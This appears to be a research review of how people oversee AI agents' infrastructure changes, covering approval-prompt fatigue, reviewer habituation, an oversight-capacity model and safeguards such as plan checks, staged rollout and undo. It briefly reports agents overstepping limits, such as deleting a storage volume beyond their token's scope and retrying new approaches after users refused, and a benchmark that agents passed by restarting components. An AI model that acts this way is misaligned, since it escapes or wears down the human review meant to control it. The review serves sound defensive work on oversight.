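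Knowing about the risks of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

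Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most (77%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges.

This is a sensible way to ration attention if dangerous requests look dangerous. But 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% focus on the command or its title. Neither check shows what a command like `terraform apply "tfplan"` will change, because it names only the saved plan.

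Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a figure from Anthropic that Salerno and colleagues cite. This approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests users miss, though people sometimes quote it as if it showed that reviewers miss nearly everything. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and the user refuses 70. The approval rate is 93% whether the user refused all 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, or refused 70 harmless requests and approved every harmful one.

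A 93% approval rate proves that the user approved a harmful request only if more than 7% of requests were harmful. If 200 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the user approved at least 130 of them, or 65%, because they refused only 70 requests in total. If nearly all of an agent's requests are fine, an excellent reviewer should approve nearly all of them. To measure its own miss rate, a company could occasionally insert fake requests that a careful person would refuse but that can't do damage, and count how many are approved.

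Reports of actual damage are also easy to misread, because often no person reviewed the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision (six reports were in both groups).

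105 out of 290 is not a miss rate either, because most of those cases show what happens without review and, as with the incident lists, refused commands rarely appear. The 31 uninformative prompts are more useful for improving approval, because more attention from reviewers wouldn't have helped much. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

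Agents' file changes also get less review than people's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI research projects on GitHub, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. If reviewers notice 40% of the faults in the changes they read but read only 72% of changes, they catch about 29% of all faults.

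Some evidence suggests that lighter review does little harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that had told its engineers to double their output. If careless review had let through more faults in AI-written changes, the engineers responsible for those changes should have needed to make more fixes afterwards. They did make fixes within a week more often, by 5.3 percentage points, but they also added new features more often, by 4.8 points. They seem to have been busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because they couldn't tell whether a fix was for the earlier change or for something else.

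### Why infrastructure is harder to review

Reviewers can often tell what ordinary code does by reading it. With an infrastructure change, much of the effect depends on things that aren't in the text, such as AWS's rule that a database can be encrypted only when it is created. Even a short command can have an unexpected effect. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and instead deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is the command line's shorthand for that directory.

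The effect also depends on the state of the live system. The line that turns on encryption is harmless if the orders database doesn't exist yet, because Terraform creates an encrypted database. But if the database already contains three years of orders, the same line destroys it. A reviewer who approved this edit for a new service last week can't conclude from that approval that it is safe today.

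*Shall We Approve?* (2026) demonstrates the problem using pairs of workspaces in which an agent proposes the same command, such as `make clean && make`, but the command is dangerous in one workspace and safe in the other. Language models acting as approvers blocked both dangerous and safe commands when they judged only the text. Predictions of a command's effects reduced harm but not needless refusals, while information about the effects observed in a trial run reduced both. People might reason better than these models, but they can't distinguish identical commands by their text either.

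Some effects appear only under load. Suppose an agent lowers a database's connection limit from 500 to 100 to save memory. The diff shows one number reduced, and the plan shows an update that destroys nothing. Every check passes because the test system never opens more than 40 connections. On Monday morning the live service needs 300 connections, and two thirds of them fail. A reviewer could have prevented this only by knowing the Monday peak or looking it up, and nothing in the diff, plan or check results suggests looking it up.

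Infrastructure reviewers usually can't experiment. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 26 of the 28 successful fixes came after participants had produced evidence about a particular risk, typically by running the program on their own input. A reviewer can't replace a live orders database just to see what happens. A team can try the change on a copy, but the copy may lack what makes the change dangerous, such as customers who are still placing orders.

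It is also hard to give reviewers the kind of instruction that worked well in *Less is More*. That experiment had an agreed answer to what counted as a security problem, but cloud security practitioners have barely agreed on which infrastructure requests involve a security decision. The worst faults may also have nothing to do with security, like the connection limit, which a security review would not catch.

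### Who would catch the replaced database

The edit to the orders database could go to several different reviewers, and their chances of stopping it would vary a great deal.

- **A colleague who sees only the diff** would probably approve it. To object, they would have to know AWS's rule about encryption, much as developers had to recognise the less familiar vulnerability that only 21% found. Somebody who has lost a database this way before would spot it immediately.
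- **A security specialist who sees only the diff** might be even more likely to approve it. If the task is to check that data is encrypted, the edit is correct.
- **An engineer approving commands in a terminal** would catch it only by stopping to print the saved plan, however carefully they read the request.
- **A colleague who has the plan and knows to look for destroyed storage** would very likely catch it, because the words "forces replacement" are right there. The risk is a long plan in which the database comes after forty harmless changes.

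Noticing the database replacement isn't quite enough to tell whether the change is safe, because the British government's safe procedure also ends in a replacement. Whoever runs the orders service is most likely to know whether there is a good snapshot and whether the application has stopped writing to the old database.

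## What alert fatigue studies show about frequent approval requests

Most of the review experiments asked people to judge one change or a few short tasks, but an engineer supervising an agent may have to answer many more requests. Zhong and colleagues write that some users turn approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Developers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. A reviewer who notices 40% of faults when fresh may notice fewer by the hundredth request.

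Nobody seems to have measured how frequent approval requests affect people who review infrastructure changes. But hospitals and security teams have dealt with large numbers of alerts for years, and psychologists have studied how people search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage. "Alert fatigue" covers at least four problems: people can get more requests than they have time to consider, stop trusting a system that is often wrong, stop noticing a message that always looks the same, or miss a fault because faults are so rare that they no longer expect one. Sending fewer requests helps a reviewer who is short of time but may do nothing for one who has stopped expecting faults.

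### More requests than people have time for

The most useful study of overload is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), an observational analysis of three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software showed reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them.

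Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians with more visits per year accepted reminders about as often as those with fewer.

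This suggests that interruptions within a task matter more than the total amount of work. But the number of visits in a year measures how much a clinician works, not how rushed each visit is. Ignoring reminders may also partly cause the repetition, because a clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again. Ancker and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

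### Distrust after false alarms

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 52 volunteers at a university played junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, and passed the suspicious ones to a senior colleague. Half of the volunteers saw a set with 25 real alarms, and the rest saw a set with only seven. None of the volunteers knew how reliable the alarms were.

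People with more false alarms did not catch significantly fewer attacks. The median share they caught was higher than the other group's (86% compared with 83%), but their average was lower (69% compared with 78%). With only seven real alarms per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. The people with more false alarms also took longer, at a median of 19 minutes compared with 13, so they were not just clicking through the alarms.

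In the group with 43 false alarms, only 33% of the alarms people passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The averages imply that both groups passed on roughly a quarter of the false alarms they saw, so the gap comes from the number of false alarms rather than from worse judgement.

An hour may be too short for distrust to develop. Layman and Roden cite other experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators responded to about that share of alarms. At 25%, an operator who does this will ignore most of the real problems. Operators who could not check the alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them. An engineer whose approval request shows only the name of a saved plan is in a similar position, and approving everything is the quicker choice.

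### Messages that always look the same

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested for it by having students install and rate three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. About a third of the permission screens listed something dangerous, such as deleting the user's photos. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, so accepting one of these screens was a clear mistake.

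Some students always saw the same screen design, while others saw designs that kept changing. Over the three weeks, students who saw the same design became substantially less likely to refuse dangerous apps. Refusals fell much more slowly in the other group and were still common at the end. Students in both groups could have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted, so the difference probably comes from the design.

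The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day, so even a few prompts a day can cause habituation. In a related laboratory experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, though the recovery shrank each day.

*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an even faster decline in the time people spent on a repeated message, from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. Few people need 15 seconds for a message they have already read twice, but a shorter look is a problem when the same words can have different effects, as with a command to apply a saved Terraform plan.

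Habituation doesn't always appear. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance, but they cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

The closest field evidence on agents comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving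 and 28% became less so.

The changes did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

But the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, because a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weak because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so the results could reflect improving agents as well as increasingly careless reviewers.

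### Faults that people no longer expect

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was there, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not significantly less affected than novices.

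The earlier review experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch rare faults, because faults were common in those experiments. In the ones by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Yan, for example, more than a third of what people checked was wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of faults when they are common would catch only about 11% when they are rare, if rarity raised their threshold for reporting a problem as much as it did for Wolfe's participants.

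That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect is larger when people learn after every answer whether they were right, which happens in many laboratories but seldom in code review. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies that found little were less likely to be published. But engineers do get misleading feedback, because an approved change that causes no immediate trouble seems fine even if it left an access policy too broad.

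Boredom may be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If the same is true of approval requests, shorter sessions may help reviewers more than warnings to be careful.

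### Justified and mistaken overrides

Hospitals have the most field data on alert fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about their prescriptions and found average override rates ranging from 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, often without recording a reason.

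A high override rate doesn't by itself show harm. For example, a clinician can reasonably override an allergy alert if the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. Experts within a study usually agreed with one another, so much of this spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the standards for judging overrides. Some overrides do harm patients, however. All five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

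*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives enough detail to estimate roughly how many useful alerts doctors dismiss. Primary care practices received 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers examined 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate. The others put patients at risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. At these rates, out of every 100 alerts, doctors accepted 40, rightly overrode about 41 and wrongly overrode about 19. If all 40 accepted alerts were warranted, doctors dismissed 19 of 59 warranted alerts, or 32%. That is serious, but about half the 60% override rate. The researchers sampled the doctors who overrode the most, so the true figure may be lower.

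Doctors are also selective about which alerts they override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick.

Layman and Roden, citing research from 2000 and 2003, report that typically more than 90% of alarms in security operations centres are false, and sometimes as many as 99%. Analysts in these centres watch a company's systems for attacks. They distinguish false alarms from "benign triggers", where the detection rule worked but the company has accepted the condition, such as an old version of Java that it still needs. A warning about the planned replacement in the British government's database playbook would be a benign trigger.

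There is less evidence about on-call engineers. The Kiro team's agent handles roughly eight investigations a day, which gives some idea of one team's load but doesn't show how many real failures engineers would miss if they handled those alarms themselves.

### What happens when people get fewer alerts

Override rates are a poor measure of whether removing alerts has helped. Suppose doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 of those 90. Doctors now override 40 of the remaining 50, so the rate falls from 90% to 80% even if no one reads the remaining alerts more carefully. A better test is whether people catch more of the real problems, including any that the removed alerts would have revealed.

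There is little evidence that reducing false alarms helps people detect more real attacks. In Layman and Roden's experiment, a lower share of false alarms saved time but didn't significantly improve detection. The researchers knew which alarms were false, whereas a company's filter can remove a real one by mistake. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that the exceptions security teams add to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. An exception that made sense at first could hide a real attack years later.

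Yan tested one way to reduce approval requests. Some participants wrote rules in advance for their assistant, which then asked them only about actions the rules left for them to decide. In the initial sample, the share of the assistant's overreaching actions that they blocked was 25 percentage points lower than among participants who reviewed every action. The 95% interval is wide, from 10 to 40 points, because only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. Across all participants, those with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while those who reviewed everything approved 40%. This comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which requests they saw, but it gives no sign that fewer requests made them more careful.

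Other researchers have tried to keep people alert without changing the number of decisions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

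Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting known targets among ordinary searches and telling people afterwards how they had done (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target they had planted. In a breast-screening task, planted cases did not improve detection over double screening, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

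A company could use fake approval requests to measure how often its reviewers miss faults. These requests might also make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps not to the faults that matter most. An engineer who regularly sees fake requests to delete a database may get no better at spotting a connection limit that is too low.

### A model in which more review lets more through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when reviewers tire. A language model gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and a person reviews the rest. A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer missed it. The reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests *n* already reviewed:

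*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests up to which the reviewer catches everything. Each request beyond *C* lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 25, reliability is 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. In that case, the last 60 requests arrived after the reviewer's reliability had fallen to 20%, so the reviewer missed four out of five dangerous actions among them.

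The result also depends on the risk scores being better than chance. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they review, while a dangerous action that runs automatically is never caught. Skipping some reviews leaves the reviewer more attention for the others, but this helps only if the skipped actions are mostly harmless. If the software skipped reviews at random, reviewing everything would be the best policy, however tired the reviewer became.

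Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which no experiment on real reviewers supports, and that reviewers never recover, although Vance and colleagues saw partial recovery overnight. The model shows that reviewing more requests can be less safe under plausible assumptions, but a company can't use it to determine whether its engineers' capacity is 25 requests a day or 250.

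### How approving a change differs from dismissing an alert

A doctor who dismisses an alert lets the prescription go ahead, just as an engineer who answers "yes" lets the command run. Both are in the middle of a task, and the easiest response lets them continue. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and having no interest in an unrelated prompt at that moment. But an approval request is about the task at hand, so it should be harder to ignore.

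When an on-call engineer ignores an alert, the failure continues, but ignoring an approval request leaves production unchanged while the agent waits. An overloaded reviewer who leaves requests unanswered therefore causes delays rather than bad changes. Delays are harmful during an outage, which is also when engineers are under the most pressure to approve without looking.

Refusing a request also takes more effort than approving it carelessly, which takes one keystroke. An engineer who refuses usually has to explain what to do instead, and may then get another request. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent kept trying a different approach, and that it was no longer clear whether it respected the limit. Approving a request properly takes effort too, because the engineer may have to open the plan.

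A doctor dismissing a drug alert often has better grounds for a quick decision than an engineer approving an agent's change. The doctor chose the prescription and may know that the patient has taken the drug safely before. The engineer didn't write the change and may know less about it than the agent does. Doctors who see many false alarms also learn to distrust the alerts, whereas engineers who see many harmless requests learn to trust the agent. After a hundred harmless restarts, that trust may be reasonable for restarts, but extending it to database changes is dangerous.

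Accountability might make engineers more careful, since their names are on the approvals. In laboratory searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce this effect, and motivation also reduces it. But doctors are responsible for their prescriptions too, and many still override useful alerts.

Findings on hospital alerts therefore apply best to the short prompts that interrupt an engineer in a terminal. They apply much less to pull requests, because a reviewer can open those when convenient, read the plan and ask the author questions. For pull requests, the modest rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found is a better guide than a 95% override rate.

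## What automated checks, staged rollout and undo can catch

If programs can stop most of the faults that reviewers are asked to catch, it matters less that reviewers miss so many. The evidence that programs can do this is strong for one kind of network check, promising for undo on test systems, and thin for several of the safeguards that companies use most.

### Permissions

Permissions are the first safeguard applied to a change, and they work regardless of the agent's reason for acting. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted a storage volume if its token had really been limited to web domains.

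Permissions do much less to prevent mistakes within the task. As Ji and colleagues explain, an access rule depends on the actor, the action, the object and the environment. A request to silence "that old alert" doesn't identify the object. An administrator can let an agent silence alerts in development, but can't write a rule that allows only the alert the user had in mind.

Rules that restrict only writes also miss leaks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to see which actions different rules would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could trace it to a particular action. A rule that paused writes would have stopped 18 of those actions for approval. A stricter rule would have stopped all 29, because it also treated a visit to an unapproved web page as a possible leak once the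 agent had read any data. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule needed 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler one. The 29 runs are a selected group, and a replay can't show what the agent or the user would have done after the pause.

### Checks on the file and the plan

Syntax checks and Terraform's plan step catch crude errors with little effort. In the tests by Vargas and colleagues, the plan step caught the missing values described earlier, misused functions, and circular dependencies between configuration blocks. An agent can usually correct such errors before anyone sees them.

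A policy check compares a file or plan with written rules, such as "no storage may be open to the public". It reliably finds known bad patterns but misses anything nobody has written a rule about. It also misses repairs that satisfy a rule but not its purpose. A policy check can prompt a dangerous change, as the scanner's warning about the orders database did. Studies of scanners mostly count warnings, so they give no good estimate of how many dangerous files the scanners miss.

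Rules that inspect the plan can block the edit to the orders database and count how much a change will delete. In April 2022, engineers at Atlassian, which makes project management software, ran a script to remove an old app from customers' sites. The script contained identifiers for entire sites instead of the app, and the deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. A colleague had reviewed it, but according to Atlassian the review focused on which interface the script called and how, and nobody checked the identifiers. A rule limiting each run to, say, ten site deletions would have stopped the script almost immediately.

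Plan inspection misses edits whose effects aren't in the plan, such as a connection limit that is too low for Monday morning's load. It also misses changes made outside Terraform. Nobody seems to have measured what share of harmful plans such rules catch.

### Network configuration verification

The best evidence that a program can do a reviewer's job comes from computer networks. Routers exchange information about where to send traffic, so an edit to one router can redirect traffic on another continent. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba checks such edits on the network of more than 2,000 routers that connects its data centres. Before engineers apply a change, a program called Hoyan simulates the routes and traffic that would result. The engineers specify what the change should do, for example move all traffic from path A to path B without overloading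 any link. Hoyan checks the simulation against this specification and lists examples of any violation.

Misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. The share could also have fallen because other incidents became more common, but if their number stayed the same, incidents caused by misconfiguration fell by about 96%. Alibaba reported these shares itself, and other improvements may explain part of the drop.

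Of the risks that Hoyan found in 2024, 37.5% were incorrect commands and 34.4% were flaws in the design of the change. Another 15.6% were existing mistakes on routers that nobody planned to touch, which a reviewer of the change would have almost no chance of seeing. In one case, engineers had installed a routing policy on two routers but left part of it out on one of them. The omission was harmless at first, but it meant that a later change would have sent traffic on a detour and overloaded a link.

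Hoyan, Alibaba's network configuration verifier, checks only what engineers ask it to check. One engineer correctly specified the intended effects of a change but forgot to add that everything else should stay the same. The change passed Hoyan's checks but altered other routes, and Alibaba had to roll it back. Hoyan now adds that condition by default.

*Relational Network Verification* (2024) explains why such specifications are hard to write for older tools, which check only the network after the change. An engineer using one would have to describe the correct behaviour of about a million classes of traffic. A tool that compares the network before and after the change needs only a description of what should differ. Terraform's plan is useful for the same reason.

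The faults that a check misses tend to be ones it can't model. Hoyan, Alibaba's network verifier, at first checked mainly whether traffic could reach its destination. Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* that misconfiguration still caused about 30% of Alibaba's network outages over the next three years. More than 90% of those outages involved traffic load, which the early version didn't simulate. Alibaba then added traffic simulation. The misconfigurations that still cause incidents, such as wrong packet size limits, are outside the current version's scope.

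*Aether* (2026) reports that network verification tools remain largely unused in production, with a few exceptions. Routers are also easier to simulate than most systems because they follow known protocols. No general tool can predict how a company's own software will behave with fewer database connections.

### A second model as reviewer

A cheaper option is to have a second language model review each change. Nobody seems to have published how often this catches bad infrastructure changes. Detection rates from ordinary code review would be a poor substitute, because you often can't tell what an infrastructure change will do from its text alone.

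*Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that writes and verifies network configurations. The paper compares configurations that passed verification immediately with those that needed correction. The verifier itself sorted them into these groups, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults the verifier missed. The paper leaves that measurement to future work.

Two models can easily miss the same fault. They learn from much of the same public text, so if most examples treat encryption as an on/off setting, both models may too. They often read the same diff, and the second may also read the first one's persuasive explanation. Some faulty configurations in the ReGeNet study assumed a gateway or a connection that might not exist. A second model given the same request could make the same assumption.

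Models also misjudge which actions are harmless. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, a model recommended the lowest-risk rating for a browser tool because it overlooked an option that makes the tool write a file. A second model will probably catch more if it has different information from the first, such as the plan, last week's peak traffic or the results of a trial run.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout tests a change on the real system, whereas checks before deployment rely on a description or model of it. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine, moves on to a small region and then larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach every region. Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Netflix compares the old and new versions statistically instead of having someone watch a dashboard.

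A staged rollout can catch faults that nobody predicted, as long as they quickly affect something the company measures. Stripe had 1,100 automatic rollbacks in a year, so staged rollouts probably catch many faults, though some of those rollbacks may have been false alarms.

Cloudflare had an outage on 20 February 2026 that a staged rollout would probably have kept small. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which then announces them to the rest of the internet. Engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new task asked for the list of addresses awaiting deletion with this request:

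```
/v1/prefixes?pending_delete
```

The receiving program expected a value after `pending_delete`. There was none, so it returned every customer address block, and the task began deleting them all. The change had passed code review and testing, but both had focused on the steps a customer would take, and nobody had tested the task running by itself.

The task worked through the list gradually and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks (25%) when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. An automatic halt after five minutes would have limited the withdrawals to about 110 blocks. Cloudflare had no such halt for these changes, but planned one that would trip when withdrawals are too fast or too broad. In *Code Orange* (May 2026), Cloudflare announced that it had finished a wider programme to make configuration changes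 safer.

Stopping the task didn't restore service. Some customers could announce their addresses again themselves, but about 300 address blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to restore those manually. The outage lasted just over five hours according to the report's timeline, but 6 hours and 7 minutes according to its introduction.

A staged rollout did not stop the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025. According to Microsoft, the faulty settings did their damage only after a delay, so they passed the health checks during the rollout and spread worldwide. They also overwrote the "last known good" copy Microsoft kept for recovery. Longer stages might have helped, but only if Microsoft had known how long to wait.

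Earlier that month, Microsoft's protection system had correctly blocked another incompatible configuration, but a manual override let it through. Pausing a rollout can also cause problems when the updates resume. After a separate incident, Microsoft's *Azure status history* listed a fix to keep paused updates from resuming on many network gateways at once.

Some changes can't be staged because they can't be divided, such as replacing a single database. Others cause problems that may not appear until the rollout is over. Vercel's four stages take 24 hours, so a change that starts on Friday evening would reach everyone before Monday's peak traffic could expose a problem. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. At least one had shown no problems in several weeks of internal testing.

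### How Stratus undoes its repairs

If a fault reaches production, the remaining safeguard is to undo it. Stratus, which had the best repair rate in SREGym, is built around this idea. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents. A detection agent and a diagnosis agent can only read, a mitigation agent carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses the ones that fail. Ordinary program code decides which agent runs, and only one agent can change the system at a time.

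Stratus treats each attempted repair as a transaction:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each change, Stratus saves the earlier state of the affected component on a stack.
3. Stratus compares the severity of the failure before and after. If the severity hasn't risen, it keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent works back through the stack and restores each saved state.

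Severity is a weighted sum:

*µ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

Chen and colleagues prove that after any attempted repair, the severity is no higher than when Stratus detected the failure, with a complete crash counted as infinitely severe. This holds because reading the system's state doesn't change it, Stratus keeps a repair only if it hasn't raised the severity, and undoing a repair returns the system to its earlier state.

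The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent is making changes. To make the first assumption more realistic, Stratus blocks commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that application data and effects on outside systems may need more than a simple restore.

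The guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of harm. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service, installs a bad version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before Stratus restores it to 15. The paper calls the two higher values "hidden", but they are hidden only from the other agents, and customers would still be affected. Severity also includes only what the company measures, so if a repair emptied the orders table and this cleared the alerts, the formula would count it as an improvement. Undo could also overwrite changes made by an engineer working on the same system.

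Chen and colleagues removed parts of Stratus to test how much undo contributes. All three versions below used GPT-4o on the same 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark.

| Version | Problems repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

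Retries alone repaired only one more problem, which suggests that failed repairs left the system harder to fix. This supports Hochstein's worry about agents that keep trying, but it also suggests undoing each failed repair before trying again. The best of the other agents, none of which had undo, repaired six of the 13 problems.

Stratus repaired half of 18 problems from ITBench, compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. The weakness in ITBench mentioned earlier makes this result less impressive, because it let Stratus pass eight of the problems by restarting components.

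Tests on thirteen problems with an old model are limited evidence that undo can be trusted in production. Stratus also retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems, and each failed attempt could disturb real customers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that all production reports on operations agents come from the companies that built them and that none have been independently replicated.

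### Where undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

Deleted data fails the first condition if there is no backup, but even with one, recovery can be slow. Atlassian's script could either mark sites for deletion, which was recoverable, or delete them permanently, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. Engineers ran it in the permanent mode. Atlassian had backups but did not finish restoring customers until 18 April, nearly two weeks after the deletion. Atlassian (2022) later described plans to make deletions recoverable across all its systems and to delay the deletion of whole sites. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, these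 changes would give people time to notice a mistake.

Leaked secrets fail the third condition. A team can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo what somebody has already done with the old one. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and found 203 that do more than read. They put 115 of these (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes sending information to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. A co-author checked 148 tools, mostly by approving a model's suggestions, and agreed with the draft rating for only 75. For most of the others, the co-author chose a less reversible class.

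For payments and messages, the best available remedy is often a second action that compensates for the first, such as a refund or a correction. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers attach a compensating action to each step of a process. If a later step fails, the tool runs these actions in reverse order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that rollback is their rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

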